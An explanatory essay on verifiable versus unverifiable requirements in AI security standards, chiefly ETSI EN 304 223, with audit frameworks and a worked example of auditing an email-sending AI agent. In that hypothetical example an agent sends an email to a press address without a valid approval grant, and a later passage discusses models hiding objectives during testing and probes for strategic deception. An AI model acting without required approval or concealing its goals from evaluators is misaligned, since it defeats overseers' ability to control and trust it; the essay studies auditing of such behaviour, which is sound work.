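# Verifiable and unverifiable security requirements in AI standards

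## What does it mean to verify a security requirement?

AI security standards set out how developers and operators must protect AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse. They consist largely of requirements, which state what an organisation or system must do or be. An independent auditor can determine whether some of these requirements have been met. Others allow a company to claim it has met them when no obtainable evidence could settle the claim. A recent European standard contains clear examples of both.

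ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, so that recipients can check that the components are authentic (provision 5.2.4-1.2). Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems' design and implementation "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes.

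An auditor knows how to check the hash provision. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a public procedure computes from a file. If one bit of the file changes, the string changes too, and with a sound procedure nobody has a practical way to build a different file with the same string. So the auditor lists the components the developer has released, looks for a published hash for each, downloads the files, computes their hashes and compares them with the published ones. A missing hash or a mismatch is a failure, and a different auditor would reach the same answer. The provision doesn't specify a hash procedure, so a developer could meet its wording with an outdated one that attackers know how to defeat, but the auditor can at least see which procedure the developer used.

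The "withstand" provision gives the auditor much less guidance. It does not specify which attacks the system must withstand, who mounts them or how many tries they get. Suppose the auditor's testers break the system on 3 of 1,000 attempts. The system fails under a strict reading, which probably no current chatbot would satisfy, but passes under a loose one because it defeated the other 997 attacks. The provision does not specify which reading is correct. The strict one is hard to believe, because ETSI concedes in provision 5.1.3-4 of the same standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls their operators apply. Even if the testers had found nothing, their result would cover only the attacks they thought of.

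A requirement can use the word "withstand" and still be verifiable. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for the agency's engineers, gives "The structure shall withstand loads of…" as a model sentence. The requirement can be verified because the engineer has to fill in the blank with a load that a test rig can apply.

Much of what follows concerns three kinds of attack. In model weight theft, an attacker copies the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and so obtains the model itself. In data poisoning, an attacker plants malicious data in a training set to compromise the trained system's performance or behavior. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows those instructions instead of its operator's. The injection is indirect when the text reaches the model through something it processes, such as a web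 page or an e-mail.

### Who writes standards, and what force they have

Committees write standards, mostly by consensus. The committee for securing artificial intelligence at ETSI, a European standards organisation, produced EN 304 223. It built on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a British government code of practice, according to a January 2026 notice on Wired-Gov. ETSI first published the text as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard that December. It gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

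The international bodies ISO and IEC work through national members, and a joint standard on information technology needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. The engineers' association IEEE relies on unpaid volunteers, who need not be members. In the foreword to their joint standard on requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2011) state that IEEE "does not independently evaluate, test, or verify" the accuracy of the information in its standards. A published standard is therefore evidence that a group of informed people agreed on a text, but not that the text works or that anyone can check compliance with it.

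Unlike a law, a standard is not binding unless a law or contract refers to it. IEEE (1998) describes the use of an IEEE standard as "wholly voluntary". The Estonian catalogue entry for the ETSI standard, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" in the field for the directives or regulations behind the document. In the European Union, standards acquire force through harmonised standards, which a recognised European body adopts at the European Commission's request to put EU law into practice. In the United States, they often acquire it through contracts. The requirements in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) SP 800-171 apply to private companies that handle sensitive government information largely because agencies write them into agreements.

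An organisation meets a requirement by putting controls in place, which are safeguards such as a lock, a password rule or a cap on how often a customer may query a model. Requirements and controls are easy to confuse, but an auditor has to distinguish them. ETSI, for instance, requires developers who offer outside access to a model to apply controls that mitigate attacks through that access, and mentions a cap on the rate of queries as an example. An auditor can quickly confirm that the cap exists, but it is harder to establish that it mitigates the attacks, as the requirement demands.

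### Self-attestation, certification and audit

Conformity assessment is the formal process of showing that something meets the requirements of a standard or law. An organisation can do this itself through self-attestation, where it checks its own compliance and signs a statement that it complies. In a third-party audit, outside assessors gather evidence and report their findings. In certification, an outside body issues a certificate, usually after an audit, declaring that the organisation or product meets a named standard.

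The EU's AI Act uses both internal and external checks, as AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains in a guide for companies. Under the "internal control" procedure, the provider of a high-risk AI system verifies its own quality management, examines its technical documentation to see whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and verifies that its development process and post-release monitoring match that documentation. The other procedure involves a notified body, an organisation that a public authority has designated to carry out such assessments. The Act prescribes internal control for most of the uses it lists as high-risk. The exception is biometric systems, whose providers may choose internal control only where harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications exist and the provider has applied them in full. After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration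 of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, which AESIA describes as an indicator of conformity and not a test of it.

None of these routes changes the requirement itself. A company can recompute its own hashes as well as an auditor can, and an auditor knows no better than the company what "withstand" means. An outsider gives people a reason to believe the result, provided that the requirement can be verified. Results also go out of date, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, gives each finding a validity period. Someone has to check again when that period ends or when the system changes in a relevant way.

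### Examine, interview, test

The most widely borrowed scheme for collecting evidence comes from NIST. SP 800-53A sets out procedures for assessing the controls in SP 800-53, NIST's large security catalogue, and NIST intends them for both self-assessments and independent assessments. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) derives a shorter set of procedures for SP 800-171 and defines the scheme's three methods. Examining means reviewing, inspecting or analysing things such as policies, records and configuration settings. Interviewing means holding discussions with the people concerned. Testing means exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing the actual results with the expected ones.

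Their worked example concerns privileged accounts, the powerful logins that administrators use. The assessor must determine that the organisation has defined which people or roles may have such accounts, that the system restricts the accounts to them, and that the holders have to use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. The list of people or roles is an organisation-defined parameter, a value that the standard leaves to the audited organisation. An assessor can confirm that the organisation made a list and kept to it, but an organisation that put half its staff on the list could still pass.

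Here is how the three methods might apply to that example and to the two ETSI provisions.

| Method | Privileged accounts | Releasing hashes | Withstanding attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Read the access policy and the list of administrator accounts | Read the release page and the list of components | Read the design documents and the analysis of threats |
| Interview | Ask administrators who gets an account, and why | Ask the release engineer who computes the hashes, and when | Ask developers which attacks they planned for |
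| Test | Try an administrator's command from an ordinary account | Recompute each hash from the downloaded file | Attack the system |

An assessor can fill in the last column as easily as the others. But the assessor could spend months on it, produce a thick file, and would still have no rule for deciding from that file whether the requirement is met.

Ross and Pillitteri allow two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The latter covers shortfalls, but it can also mean that the assessor could not get enough information to decide. Missing evidence thus counts against the organisation, which is sensible. Under this convention, an honest assessor would struggle ever to write "satisfied" beside the "withstand" provision. However, the procedures set no expectation about how many methods or pieces of evidence an assessor uses, and they let the organisations concerned decide how rigorous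 to be. A finding of "satisfied" may therefore rest on a policy document and a conversation, or on a week of testing. A policy shows what a company intended, whereas a test shows what the system did, at least under the conditions of the test.

### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a product by checking whether it meets its requirements. This differs from validation, which means checking whether those requirements were the right ones, so that a product that meets them does what people need. In its standard on the subject, IEEE (2004) defines verification as determining whether the products of an activity conform to the requirements of that activity, and validation as determining whether the software satisfies its intended use and its users' needs.

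The answers can differ widely for the hash provision. An auditor may verify that every published hash matches its file, but the hashes will also match if an attacker poisoned the training data before the model was hashed, or took over the download page and replaced both the file and its hash. The hashes protect nobody if no customer compares them with the files. A matching hash does show that a file is the same one that was hashed, which can be very useful. *Attestable Audits* (2025), for example, describes a design that puts hashes of a model's weights and code into the audit record, so that users can tell whether the model they are using is the one the auditors examined.

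Writers on audits sometimes use "verify" more broadly than engineers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and its examples include a claim about how well a safeguard works. NIST (2022) described the procedures of SP 800-53A as a way to verify that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and "achieve the desired security and privacy outcomes". That last aim is close to validation and is by far the hardest of the three to check, so a reader who sees "verified" on an audit report needs to know which of them the auditor meant. Here, "verify" has the narrow sense of establishing whether the requirement, as written, is met.

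### From software contracts to AI standards

The demand that requirements be verifiable is older than AI security. It comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that specifies what a system must do before anyone builds it. The demand arose because customers and suppliers needed a document they could later use to settle whether the supplier had delivered.

IEEE gave the classic definition in its Recommended Practice 830 in 1998. A requirement is verifiable if and only if "there exists some finite cost-effective process" by which a person or machine can check that the product meets it. This excludes checks that would never end or would cost too much. IEEE rejects statements such as "works well" and "shall usually happen" because nobody can define "well" or "usually". It also rejects a requirement that a program never enter an infinite loop, on the ground that testing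 for this is theoretically impossible. That is a little too strict, because although no general method works for every program, engineers can prove it for many particular programs. If nobody can find a way to check a requirement, IEEE advises removing or revising it.

IEEE's example of a good requirement was that a program must produce its output within 20 seconds of an event 60% of the time and within 30 seconds 100% of the time. This is a great improvement on "works well", but testing cannot fully verify it. Even if a tester times ten thousand events and finds none over 30 seconds, the requirement also covers the events that nobody timed. For ordinary software this is often a small worry, because the untimed events will probably resemble the timed ones. It is a bigger worry for security, because an attacker looks for the case that the testers missed.

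According to *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016), the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 later harmonised IEEE 830 and other documents. It first appeared in 2011, and the current edition is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018). "Verifiable" is one of nine characteristics that the standard sets out for each requirement. *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as meaning that an accepted method (inspection, analysis, demonstration or test) can confirm the requirement. That list does not include interviews. Requirements engineers check a product, but NIST's assessors also check an organisation, so they have to interview people.

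The standard offers little help on how to achieve verifiability. In *UOOR*, Naumcheva, Ebersold and colleagues (2025) found not much beyond the remark that "verifiability is enhanced when the requirement is measurable". Inthongsuk and colleagues cite a survey of 90 requirements engineers in which about 47% were unfamiliar with the standard. NASA's checklist is more practical because it lists words to keep out of a requirement, including "adequate", "appropriate", "sufficient", "robust" and "safe".

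Words like "appropriate" are common in writing about AI security. For example, the scope of a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, published in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, refers to solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The scope only introduces the standard, and the clauses that follow may be more exact. The old rule that requirements must be verifiable has also been applied to AI with little change. CSIRO's *Verifiable RAI Requirement*, guidance on responsible AI from Australia's national science agency, tells developers to attach acceptance criteria to each requirement and to revise or remove any requirement they cannot check. It notes that this is hard for some aims, such as respect for human-centred values.

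By that rule, ETSI should have revised the "withstand" provision or removed it. One reason to keep it is that a baseline that never mentioned resistance to attack would omit the main thing buyers of a secure system want. ETSI also points readers to a companion document on conformance assessment, TS 104 216, which Wired-Gov described in January 2026 as still in development. Such a document could supply what the provision lacks, but it would need to define what counts as a pass before testing starts. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) makes this condition central to its account of when an auditor can check a claim.

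## How can you tell whether a requirement is verifiable?

A requirement is verifiable if an auditor can state, before examining any files, what evidence would count as a pass and what would count as a fail, and can then obtain that evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* turns this idea into a four-part test. The paper covers claims that companies make about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails. The test also applies to requirements, because a company that says it meets a requirement is making a claim.

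To pass the test, a claim has to fix:

- the policy that the agent's actions must follow, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
- the decision rule.

"Our agent is safe" is not verifiable as written because it doesn't specify what kind of record would support it or who writes that record. The claim has to name the writers because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. It also has to specify the kind of record, because a configuration file shows what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did.

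An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every covered action met the policy. The claim is "contradicted" if the records establish that at least one covered action broke the policy. It is "supported" only if evidence shows that the records captured every covered action and that each one conformed. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record. When the violation is an absence, such as an approval that nobody gave, the auditor can establish it only if the log that should contain the approval is complete for the period. If the log is incomplete, someone may have given an approval that is missing from it.

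NIST's "other than satisfied" covers both contradicted and undecidable claims. It seems better to separate them, because a company with a contradicted claim has to change what its agent does, while a company with an undecidable one may only need to keep better records. An undecidable verdict also doesn't make the requirement itself unverifiable. If someone loses the log, a claim can be undecidable even though the requirement passes all four parts of the test.

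### The auditing standard behind the test

The method comes from accountancy. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards, covers audits of matters other than past financial accounts, such as a company's sustainability programmes. Before taking on such a job, the accountant must establish that certain preconditions hold, two of which also apply to AI claims. The criteria for judging the subject must be suitable, and the accountant must expect to obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion.

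Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliability is closest to verifiability, because reliable criteria let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "Vague descriptions of expectations" are not suitable criteria. If the preconditions for accepting a job are missing and cannot be fixed, the accountant must decline it unless a law requires it. If a law does, the report must not refer to ISAE 3000. A lack of evidence also does not justify switching to a type of audit that provides less assurance.

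ETSI's "withstand" provision seems unlikely to meet these conditions. However, IAASB lets accountants presume that criteria are suitable if a recognised body of experts issued them through a transparent process and nothing indicates otherwise. ETSI probably counts as such a body, so an accountant could accept the provision on that basis, but a careful one would treat its vagueness as a sign that it is unsuitable. That accountant could still audit the hash provision on its own, because IAASB allows an audit of only the parts that have suitable criteria, though the accountant may need to make clear in the report that it excludes the rest.

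A security auditor can fix the rule in advance without telling the company every test. For example, the two can agree that one leaked customer file is a fail, while the auditor keeps the planned attacks secret. The IAASB warns that discussing detailed procedures with a client can make those procedures too predictable.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* borrows the structure of ISAE 3000 but leaves out other parts of professional auditing, including sampling and materiality (how large an error must be before it matters). This makes its best verdict, "supported", very strict, because it requires evidence about every covered action. The IAASB, by contrast, expects that evidence will ordinarily be "persuasive rather than conclusive".

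### "A person approves every external email"

The paper works through a hypothetical example in which a firm uses an agent to read one folder of documents, summarise them and email them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The statement doesn't specify a policy version, period, record or writer, so the first step is to rewrite it.

The new claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an address outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of the firm's policy P-7. This policy relies on an authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions called grants. The agent may send such an email only if a signed-in person has already approved a grant that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. One grant may list several documents for one recipient, so a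 person can approve a batch at once.

Three records would let an auditor settle the claim: a log written by the agent, a log of grants written by the authorisation server, and a log of deliveries written by the mail gateway. Every external email must pass through the gateway, so if its log is complete for March, the auditor has the full list of emails to check.

The firm has to narrow its claim to make it checkable. The rewritten version leaves out emails without attachments, accepts batch approvals and covers only one month. Most security requirements will have to be narrowed too.

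The paper then gives the auditor five different states of the evidence:

In **State A**, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and allows the agent to email any address, although the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor can answer a question about the configuration, but can't determine whether the March claim is true, because a configuration contains no record of emails.

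**State B.** The auditor has all three records for one email, tx-19. The agent's log contains a reference to a grant. The authorisation server recorded that a user called alvarez approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later, and the attachment hash it computed matches the approved one. This email met the policy, but to verify the March claim, the auditor needs the same match for all the other emails.

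**State C.** The agent sent another email, tx-23, to a press address. Its log lists no grant, only a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface under alvarez's account. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and has no grant that covers the email, which contradicts the March claim.

**State D.** For tx-31, the agent's log records no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. No surviving record shows a grant, but one may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

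In **state E**, the agent's log has a valid signature, and each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so later changes would show. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, its log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, and the verdict stays undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

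State C best shows why the firm's original sentence was worth rewriting. Under that sentence, the firm could have pointed to the confirmation and argued that a person did approve the email. P-7 rules out that argument because it specifies what counts as approval. The verdict establishes only that no valid grant existed. None of the three logs could show what the user understood or intended.

### Three conditions for AI agents

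Auditors already look for independent records, separate approvals and complete books. AI agents make all three harder to get, because an agent often writes the only log of its own actions and may also record its own approvals. The paper sets three conditions on the evidence and proves that an auditor cannot reach a verdict of "supported" unless the evidence meets them.

The proofs compare two possible histories of March. The auditor reads exactly the same records in both, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. The auditor must therefore give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it is true, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

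The first condition is that an independent record covers the agent's actions. Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, and it shows nothing wrong. The agent could still have sent another email without a grant and left it out of the log. The auditor can rule this out with the gateway's log, because the agent doesn't write that log. The auditor should compare the two logs in both directions, looking for deliveries that the agent didn't log and for logged emails that the gateway never delivered.

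An approval must also be tied to the action's arguments, which here are the recipient and the attachment. If the independent record shows only that alvarez approved "an email", it also fits a history in which alvarez approved a different one. A person doesn't have to approve every email separately. According to the paper, an approved batch remains checkable, and separate approvals may encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.

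The last condition is completeness, which means that the log contains every event. It is easily confused with integrity, which means that nobody has altered the entries. Signatures and chained hashes help only with integrity, as State E illustrates. The paper cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. A buyer offered "tamper-proof logs" therefore still has to ask which record the agent does not write.

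The proofs assume that the gateway and the authorisation server record events accurately and that the team running the agent cannot alter their logs. Inside one firm, that means trusting one department to keep honest records about another. A regulator who suspects the whole firm would need someone outside it to keep the logs. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a gateway is little help if the agent can send mail without going through it. The method has not been tried in practice. The paper describes a trial in which testers would plant violations, delete records and count the wrong verdicts, but does not report having run it.

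### Three reasons a requirement cannot be verified

A requirement can be unverifiable because of its wording, because evidence is missing, or because no method exists for checking whether it has been met. This working division does not appear in any standard or paper cited here, but it is useful because each problem has a different remedy.

| Why nobody can verify it | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
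| The wording gives no decision rule | A system must "withstand" attacks | Write the rule before the check, in the standard or a companion document |
| The auditor cannot get the evidence | The firm lost the log that would show a grant | Require someone to create and keep the record, and give the auditor access |
| No known method could settle it | A model must have no hidden objectives | Substitute a narrower requirement that a known method can settle, and list the rest as an aim or an open risk |

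An assessor can find out why a particular requirement is unverifiable by imagining two competent auditors who have every record the company could produce. If they could still disagree about whether the company met the requirement, the problem is the wording. If they would agree, but real auditors don't have those records, the problem is a lack of evidence. If they know what would have to be true but have no way to find out whether it is, the problem is the lack of a method for checking.

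Wording is usually the easiest problem to fix. One question on NASA's checklist is whether the criteria for verification can be stated. But an auditor should look beyond the clause before calling it unverifiable, because the decision rule may be somewhere else. In draft guidance for people who write standards, ISO (2025) recommends keeping requirements separate from the methodology for showing that a product meets them, partly so that different users can choose different methodologies. With a clause like "withstand", two companies could then pass very different tests and claim to meet the same requirement. ISO's examples of what to keep out of the requirements include the kind of certificate and the choice between self-assessment and an outside body, but not the pass mark. ISO also allows test methods in a separate section of the same document where repeatable results depend on them. A standard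 can therefore include a decision rule and still follow this guidance.

Adding a number does not necessarily make a vague claim verifiable. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* examines the claim "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege", where over-privilege means that an agent has more permissions than its task needs. On one benchmark, a set of detection rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, while a rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601. The detection rules' scores on the benchmark's six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. A claim about "our evaluation" needs to specify the data source, the version tested and the trivial rule that the detection rules have to beat.

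Evidence can be missing because the company won't share it or because it no longer exists or was never created. In the first case, the auditor needs access, which depends on who the auditor is and what powers or contracts they have. The IAASB tells accountants to refuse a job if the client's restrictions would prevent them from reaching a conclusion. In the second case, access won't help. A standard can prevent this problem only by requiring the record in advance and specifying what goes in it. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically but does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

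The lack of a method is the hardest problem to fix. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments increasingly expect evidence that models have no hidden objectives, while auditors mostly observe what models do in tests. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. This is the same argument as the one about the two histories, with test transcripts in place of the agent's log. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability and can settle limited claims about bias or robustness, and object only to using the tests as proof that something hidden is absent.

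Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This result is promising, but researchers need examples of deception to train and test a probe, and the probe may miss kinds of deception they didn't think of. Seth and Sankarapu say that the study of models' internals is not yet mature enough to close the gap in verification. Even so, a requirement that can't be verified now may become verifiable, so a standards committee should revisit such requirements as research advances.

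The "withstand" provision has more than one of these problems. Its wording gives no decision rule. A committee could supply one by adopting the strict reading, under which no attack may ever succeed. The auditor would then know what counts as a failure, but would have no method for establishing that a system passes.

### Why failed attacks do not prove security

A single successful attack refutes the claim that a system is secure. A thousand failed attacks show that those thousand attacks failed, and the next one may succeed. (How far they should raise anyone's confidence is a statistical question, which matters most where a standard sets a numerical threshold.)

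The email claim has a similar asymmetry, since one bad email contradicts it and only a check of every email supports it. But an auditor can finish checking the emails, because March is over and the gateway's log lists everything the agent sent. No log can list every attack somebody might try on a system, because some attacks haven't been invented yet.

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), Herley (2016) considers the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A break-in shows that a system is outside this set, but no observation can show that a system is inside it, because a break-in may not have happened yet.

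No observation can refute the claim that some measure is necessary for security, for example that every secure password is long. Refuting it would require a short password that is known to be secure, and nobody can observe that a password is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the advice to choose a longer one. A claim that a measure is sufficient, however, is refuted by one break-in at a system that uses the measure.

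Herley therefore concludes that security advice can only accumulate, because new attacks prompt people to add measures and no observation can justify dropping one. One of Herley's examples is the rule that people should use a different password for every account. To follow it for 100 accounts with random passwords of moderate strength, a user would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

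Softer claims, such as that a measure "improves" security, are often no easier to test. If people who use the measure fare no better than people who don't, its defenders can reply that it is a second line of defence that hasn't been needed yet, that attackers found an easier route, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the data. These replies may be correct, but data cannot support a claim that no result would count against. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions arise and no difference appears, the claim is false.

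The argument applies directly to ETSI's "withstand" provision, since nobody can observe that a system will withstand all attacks. ETSI's hash provision is still verifiable, because an auditor can recompute the hashes, but nobody can test the assumption that a developer who publishes no hashes is insecure. A standard could therefore consist entirely of verifiable requirements and still contain some that do no good, and no evidence would ever lead the committee to remove them.

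Herley's argument has two limits. First, the asymmetry depends on an open-ended future. Waiting until 2028 could settle the claim that nobody will steal these model weights before then. Herley accepts that a time limit changes matters, but a buyer who must choose a system today cannot wait. Second, Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, which may be optimistic for the theft of model weights. A thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the owner may never learn that the security claim was false.

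### How far does a threat model help?

An obvious reply to Herley is to write a threat model, which describes the attackers a system must resist, including their resources, access and aims. This should turn an endless requirement into a limited one.

Herley partly accepts this reply, agreeing that once a defender has turned the threat model into a set of goals, anyone can observe whether a system meets them. For example, a requirement that a password withstand 100 million guesses by a named cracking program is as easy to check as NASA's requirement that a structure withstand a given load.

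But the goals are a substitute for what the owner wants, which is for nothing bad to happen. An attacker who watches the user type the password doesn't need to guess it. When an attack from outside the threat model succeeds, defenders usually add it to the model. Herley replies that if meeting the goals had been the real aim, defenders would have had no reason to change them.

Whether a requirement is verifiable also depends on its threat model. If the threat model lists specific attacks, such as 500 prompts in a published file, the auditor can run them all and count how many succeed. If it describes a kind of attacker, such as anyone with a customer account and a budget of £10,000, it covers every method that such a person might devise, and failed attacks cannot prove that the system resists them all. When an attack succeeds, though, the auditor can tell whether the system was required to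 resist that attacker. This kind of threat model may also be more useful, since real attackers adapt and will not keep to a published file. Some descriptions of attackers are too vague to support a conclusion either way. Herley's example is "a sufficiently motivated attacker", since if no attack comes, anyone can say that the attackers lacked motivation.

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every attack within its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Herley's example is Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a way for two parties to agree on a secret key over an open line. Its proof assumes that a certain calculation is too hard for any attacker. If that is wrong, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. But no observation can disprove an assumption about what attackers *can* do, such as the assumption that they can get hold of a company's password file, which someone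 might use to justify demanding stronger passwords. Mathematical proofs suit the cryptographic parts of an AI system. They are harder to apply to a chatbot's behaviour, because somebody would first have to state in mathematical terms what the chatbot must never do.

So a threat model also needs a decision rule. A checkable version of the "withstand" provision might give an outside team of four people ten working days, an ordinary customer account and a free choice of methods, and require that they fail to extract any document belonging to another customer. An auditor could run that test and report a pass or a fail. A pass would show only that this team failed in those ten days. The company, which may have chosen the team, would still have to persuade its customers that the attackers they worry about are no more capable than the team.

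## Which requirements in current AI security standards can be tested as written?

EN 304 223, the ETSI standard with the hash and "withstand" provisions, has 72 numbered provisions. They cover an AI system from design to disposal, including staff training and supplier checks as well as technical safeguards. *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post by Hall on behalf of the British government department behind the standard's forerunner, describes the standard as translating security principles into "clear, testable requirements". On a close reading, that description fits some provisions but not others, including those that bear most directly on whether a system resists attack.

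### "Shall" and "should"

An auditor has to start with the verbs. ETSI's *Requirements*, a help page for people who draft its documents, ties the word "shall" to requirements and allows it only in certain kinds of document, such as European Standards and technical specifications. "Should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation can ignore and still conform to the standard. (ETSI bans "must" from its own text except in quotations, so its absence from EN 304 223 means nothing.)

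Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should". Four of the 49 contain both, so an auditor has to separate the requirement from the recommendation. Under provision 5.1.2-7, for example, a company that works with an outside provider "shall" carry out a due diligence assessment and "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard.

ETSI made the vague "withstand" provision binding but left some checkable provisions as recommendations. For example, it only recommends that developers record where each piece of training data came from, such as the address of a scraped web page, and when they obtained it (5.2.4-2.1). An auditor could check that on a sample of the data in an afternoon. ETSI also only recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's behaviour (5.2.4-3). Cost may explain some of this, because keeping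 a record for every page in a huge training set is expensive, whereas developers can promise to withstand attacks at no cost until somebody tries to enforce the promise.

The split between "shall" and "should" provisions also has some odd results. Operators must log what their systems and users do, but the standard only recommends that they analyse the logs (5.4.2-2), so an operator that never reads its logs can still conform. Developers must test their systems before release, but the standard only recommends that they use independent testers (5.2.5-2.1).

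### Ten provisions of EN 304 223

The table applies the verifiability test to ten binding provisions, assuming that the company shows the auditor everything it has. The ten are not a random sample, so their proportions can't be generalized to the other 62.

| Provision | Evidence | Verdict it allows | What limits the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-1.2: release hashes for shared model components | Published hashes, and hashes that the auditor computes from the files | Pass or fail | Little, though the developer chooses the hash procedure |
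| 5.2.3-4: tell end-users before updating a model | Dated notices and release records | Pass or fail on timing | No minimum notice, so one minute is enough |
| 5.2.5-1: test all released systems as part of a security assessment | List of releases and the test reports | Pass or fail | No pass mark for the tests |
| 5.2.2-4: implement and publish a "clear and accessible" vulnerability disclosure policy | The published policy, and the company's response to a trial report | Pass or fail on publication, a judgement on the rest | No rule for "clear" |
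| 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | The logs, and actions that the auditor performs and then looks for | Fail if there are no logs, no firm pass | No list of actions and no period for keeping the logs |
| 5.2.1-1: maintain a "comprehensive" inventory of assets | The inventory, cloud bills and network scans | Fail if an asset is missing, no firm pass | No definition of "asset" and no complete list for comparison |
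| 5.1.2-6: grant the AI system only the permissions that its functions require | Granted permissions and a list of functions | Fail for a plainly unnecessary permission | The company decides what the functions are |
| 5.5.1-2: securely delete applicable data when retiring a system | Deletion records and attempts to recover the data | Fail if a copy turns up, no firm pass | No deletion method named, and no way to search everywhere |
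| 5.2.1-4.2: put "proportionate protections" around confidential weights and training data | List of protections and the risk assessment | Fail only if there are no protections | No rule for what is proportionate |
| 5.1.2-2: ensure that systems withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failure | Design documents and attack tests | None, except perhaps for a system with no defences | No attacker, effort or tolerated failure rate |

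Even provisions that can be clearly judged as met or unmet can require very little. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires a test but not a good result. If testers extracted every customer record a model could reach, and the developer filed the report and released the model the next day, the developer would still have met the provision. This developer might violate other provisions, such as the general duty to manage security risks, but those are vaguer.

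The hash provision works as well as it does partly because a released file stays the same. Cadzow (2025), chair of the committee that wrote the standard, warned in the slides *A view from ETSI TC SAI* that verifying integrity in AI would not be straightforward because "the data is always changing". A hash identifies one version of one component, so a model that keeps learning after release needs a new hash for each version. The provision doesn't specify how soon the developer has to publish each new hash.

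ETSI says the logs must support security compliance, incident investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. An auditor could test against this purpose by picking a past incident and trying to reconstruct it from the logs alone. This is a sensible test, but another auditor might pick an easier incident and reach the opposite verdict. A list of events to record and a minimum retention period would remove most of the disagreement.

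As with security claims in general, it is easier to show that a company has violated the inventory and deletion provisions than to confirm that it has complied. One forgotten server is enough to show that an inventory isn't comprehensive, but to confirm that it is, the auditor needs an independent list of everything the company owns. A cloud bill is a good start because it lists the machines the company pays for, but it won't show a partly trained copy of a model on a researcher's laptop. It also isn't clear that such a copy counts as an asset.

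Deletion is even harder to verify, because the auditor is looking for copies that should not exist. Encrypting the data from the start would help, because the company could then destroy the key, and the auditor would have to account for one small key instead of every copy of a large dataset. But the standard would have to require encryption years before the company deletes anything.

Provision 5.5.1-1 has a different problem. An auditor who applied it strictly would reach a clear verdict, but a silly one. When an organisation decides "to transfer or share ownership" of training data or a model, the provision requires it to dispose of those assets securely. Read literally, the provision requires a company that wants to share a model with a partner to destroy the model. The committee presumably meant leftover copies.

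"Proportionate protections" could mean proportionate to the value of the weights, to the likelihood of theft or to the developer's budget. These readings could lead to very different levels of protection for a small company with a valuable model. The SL5 standard for protecting model weights is far more specific.
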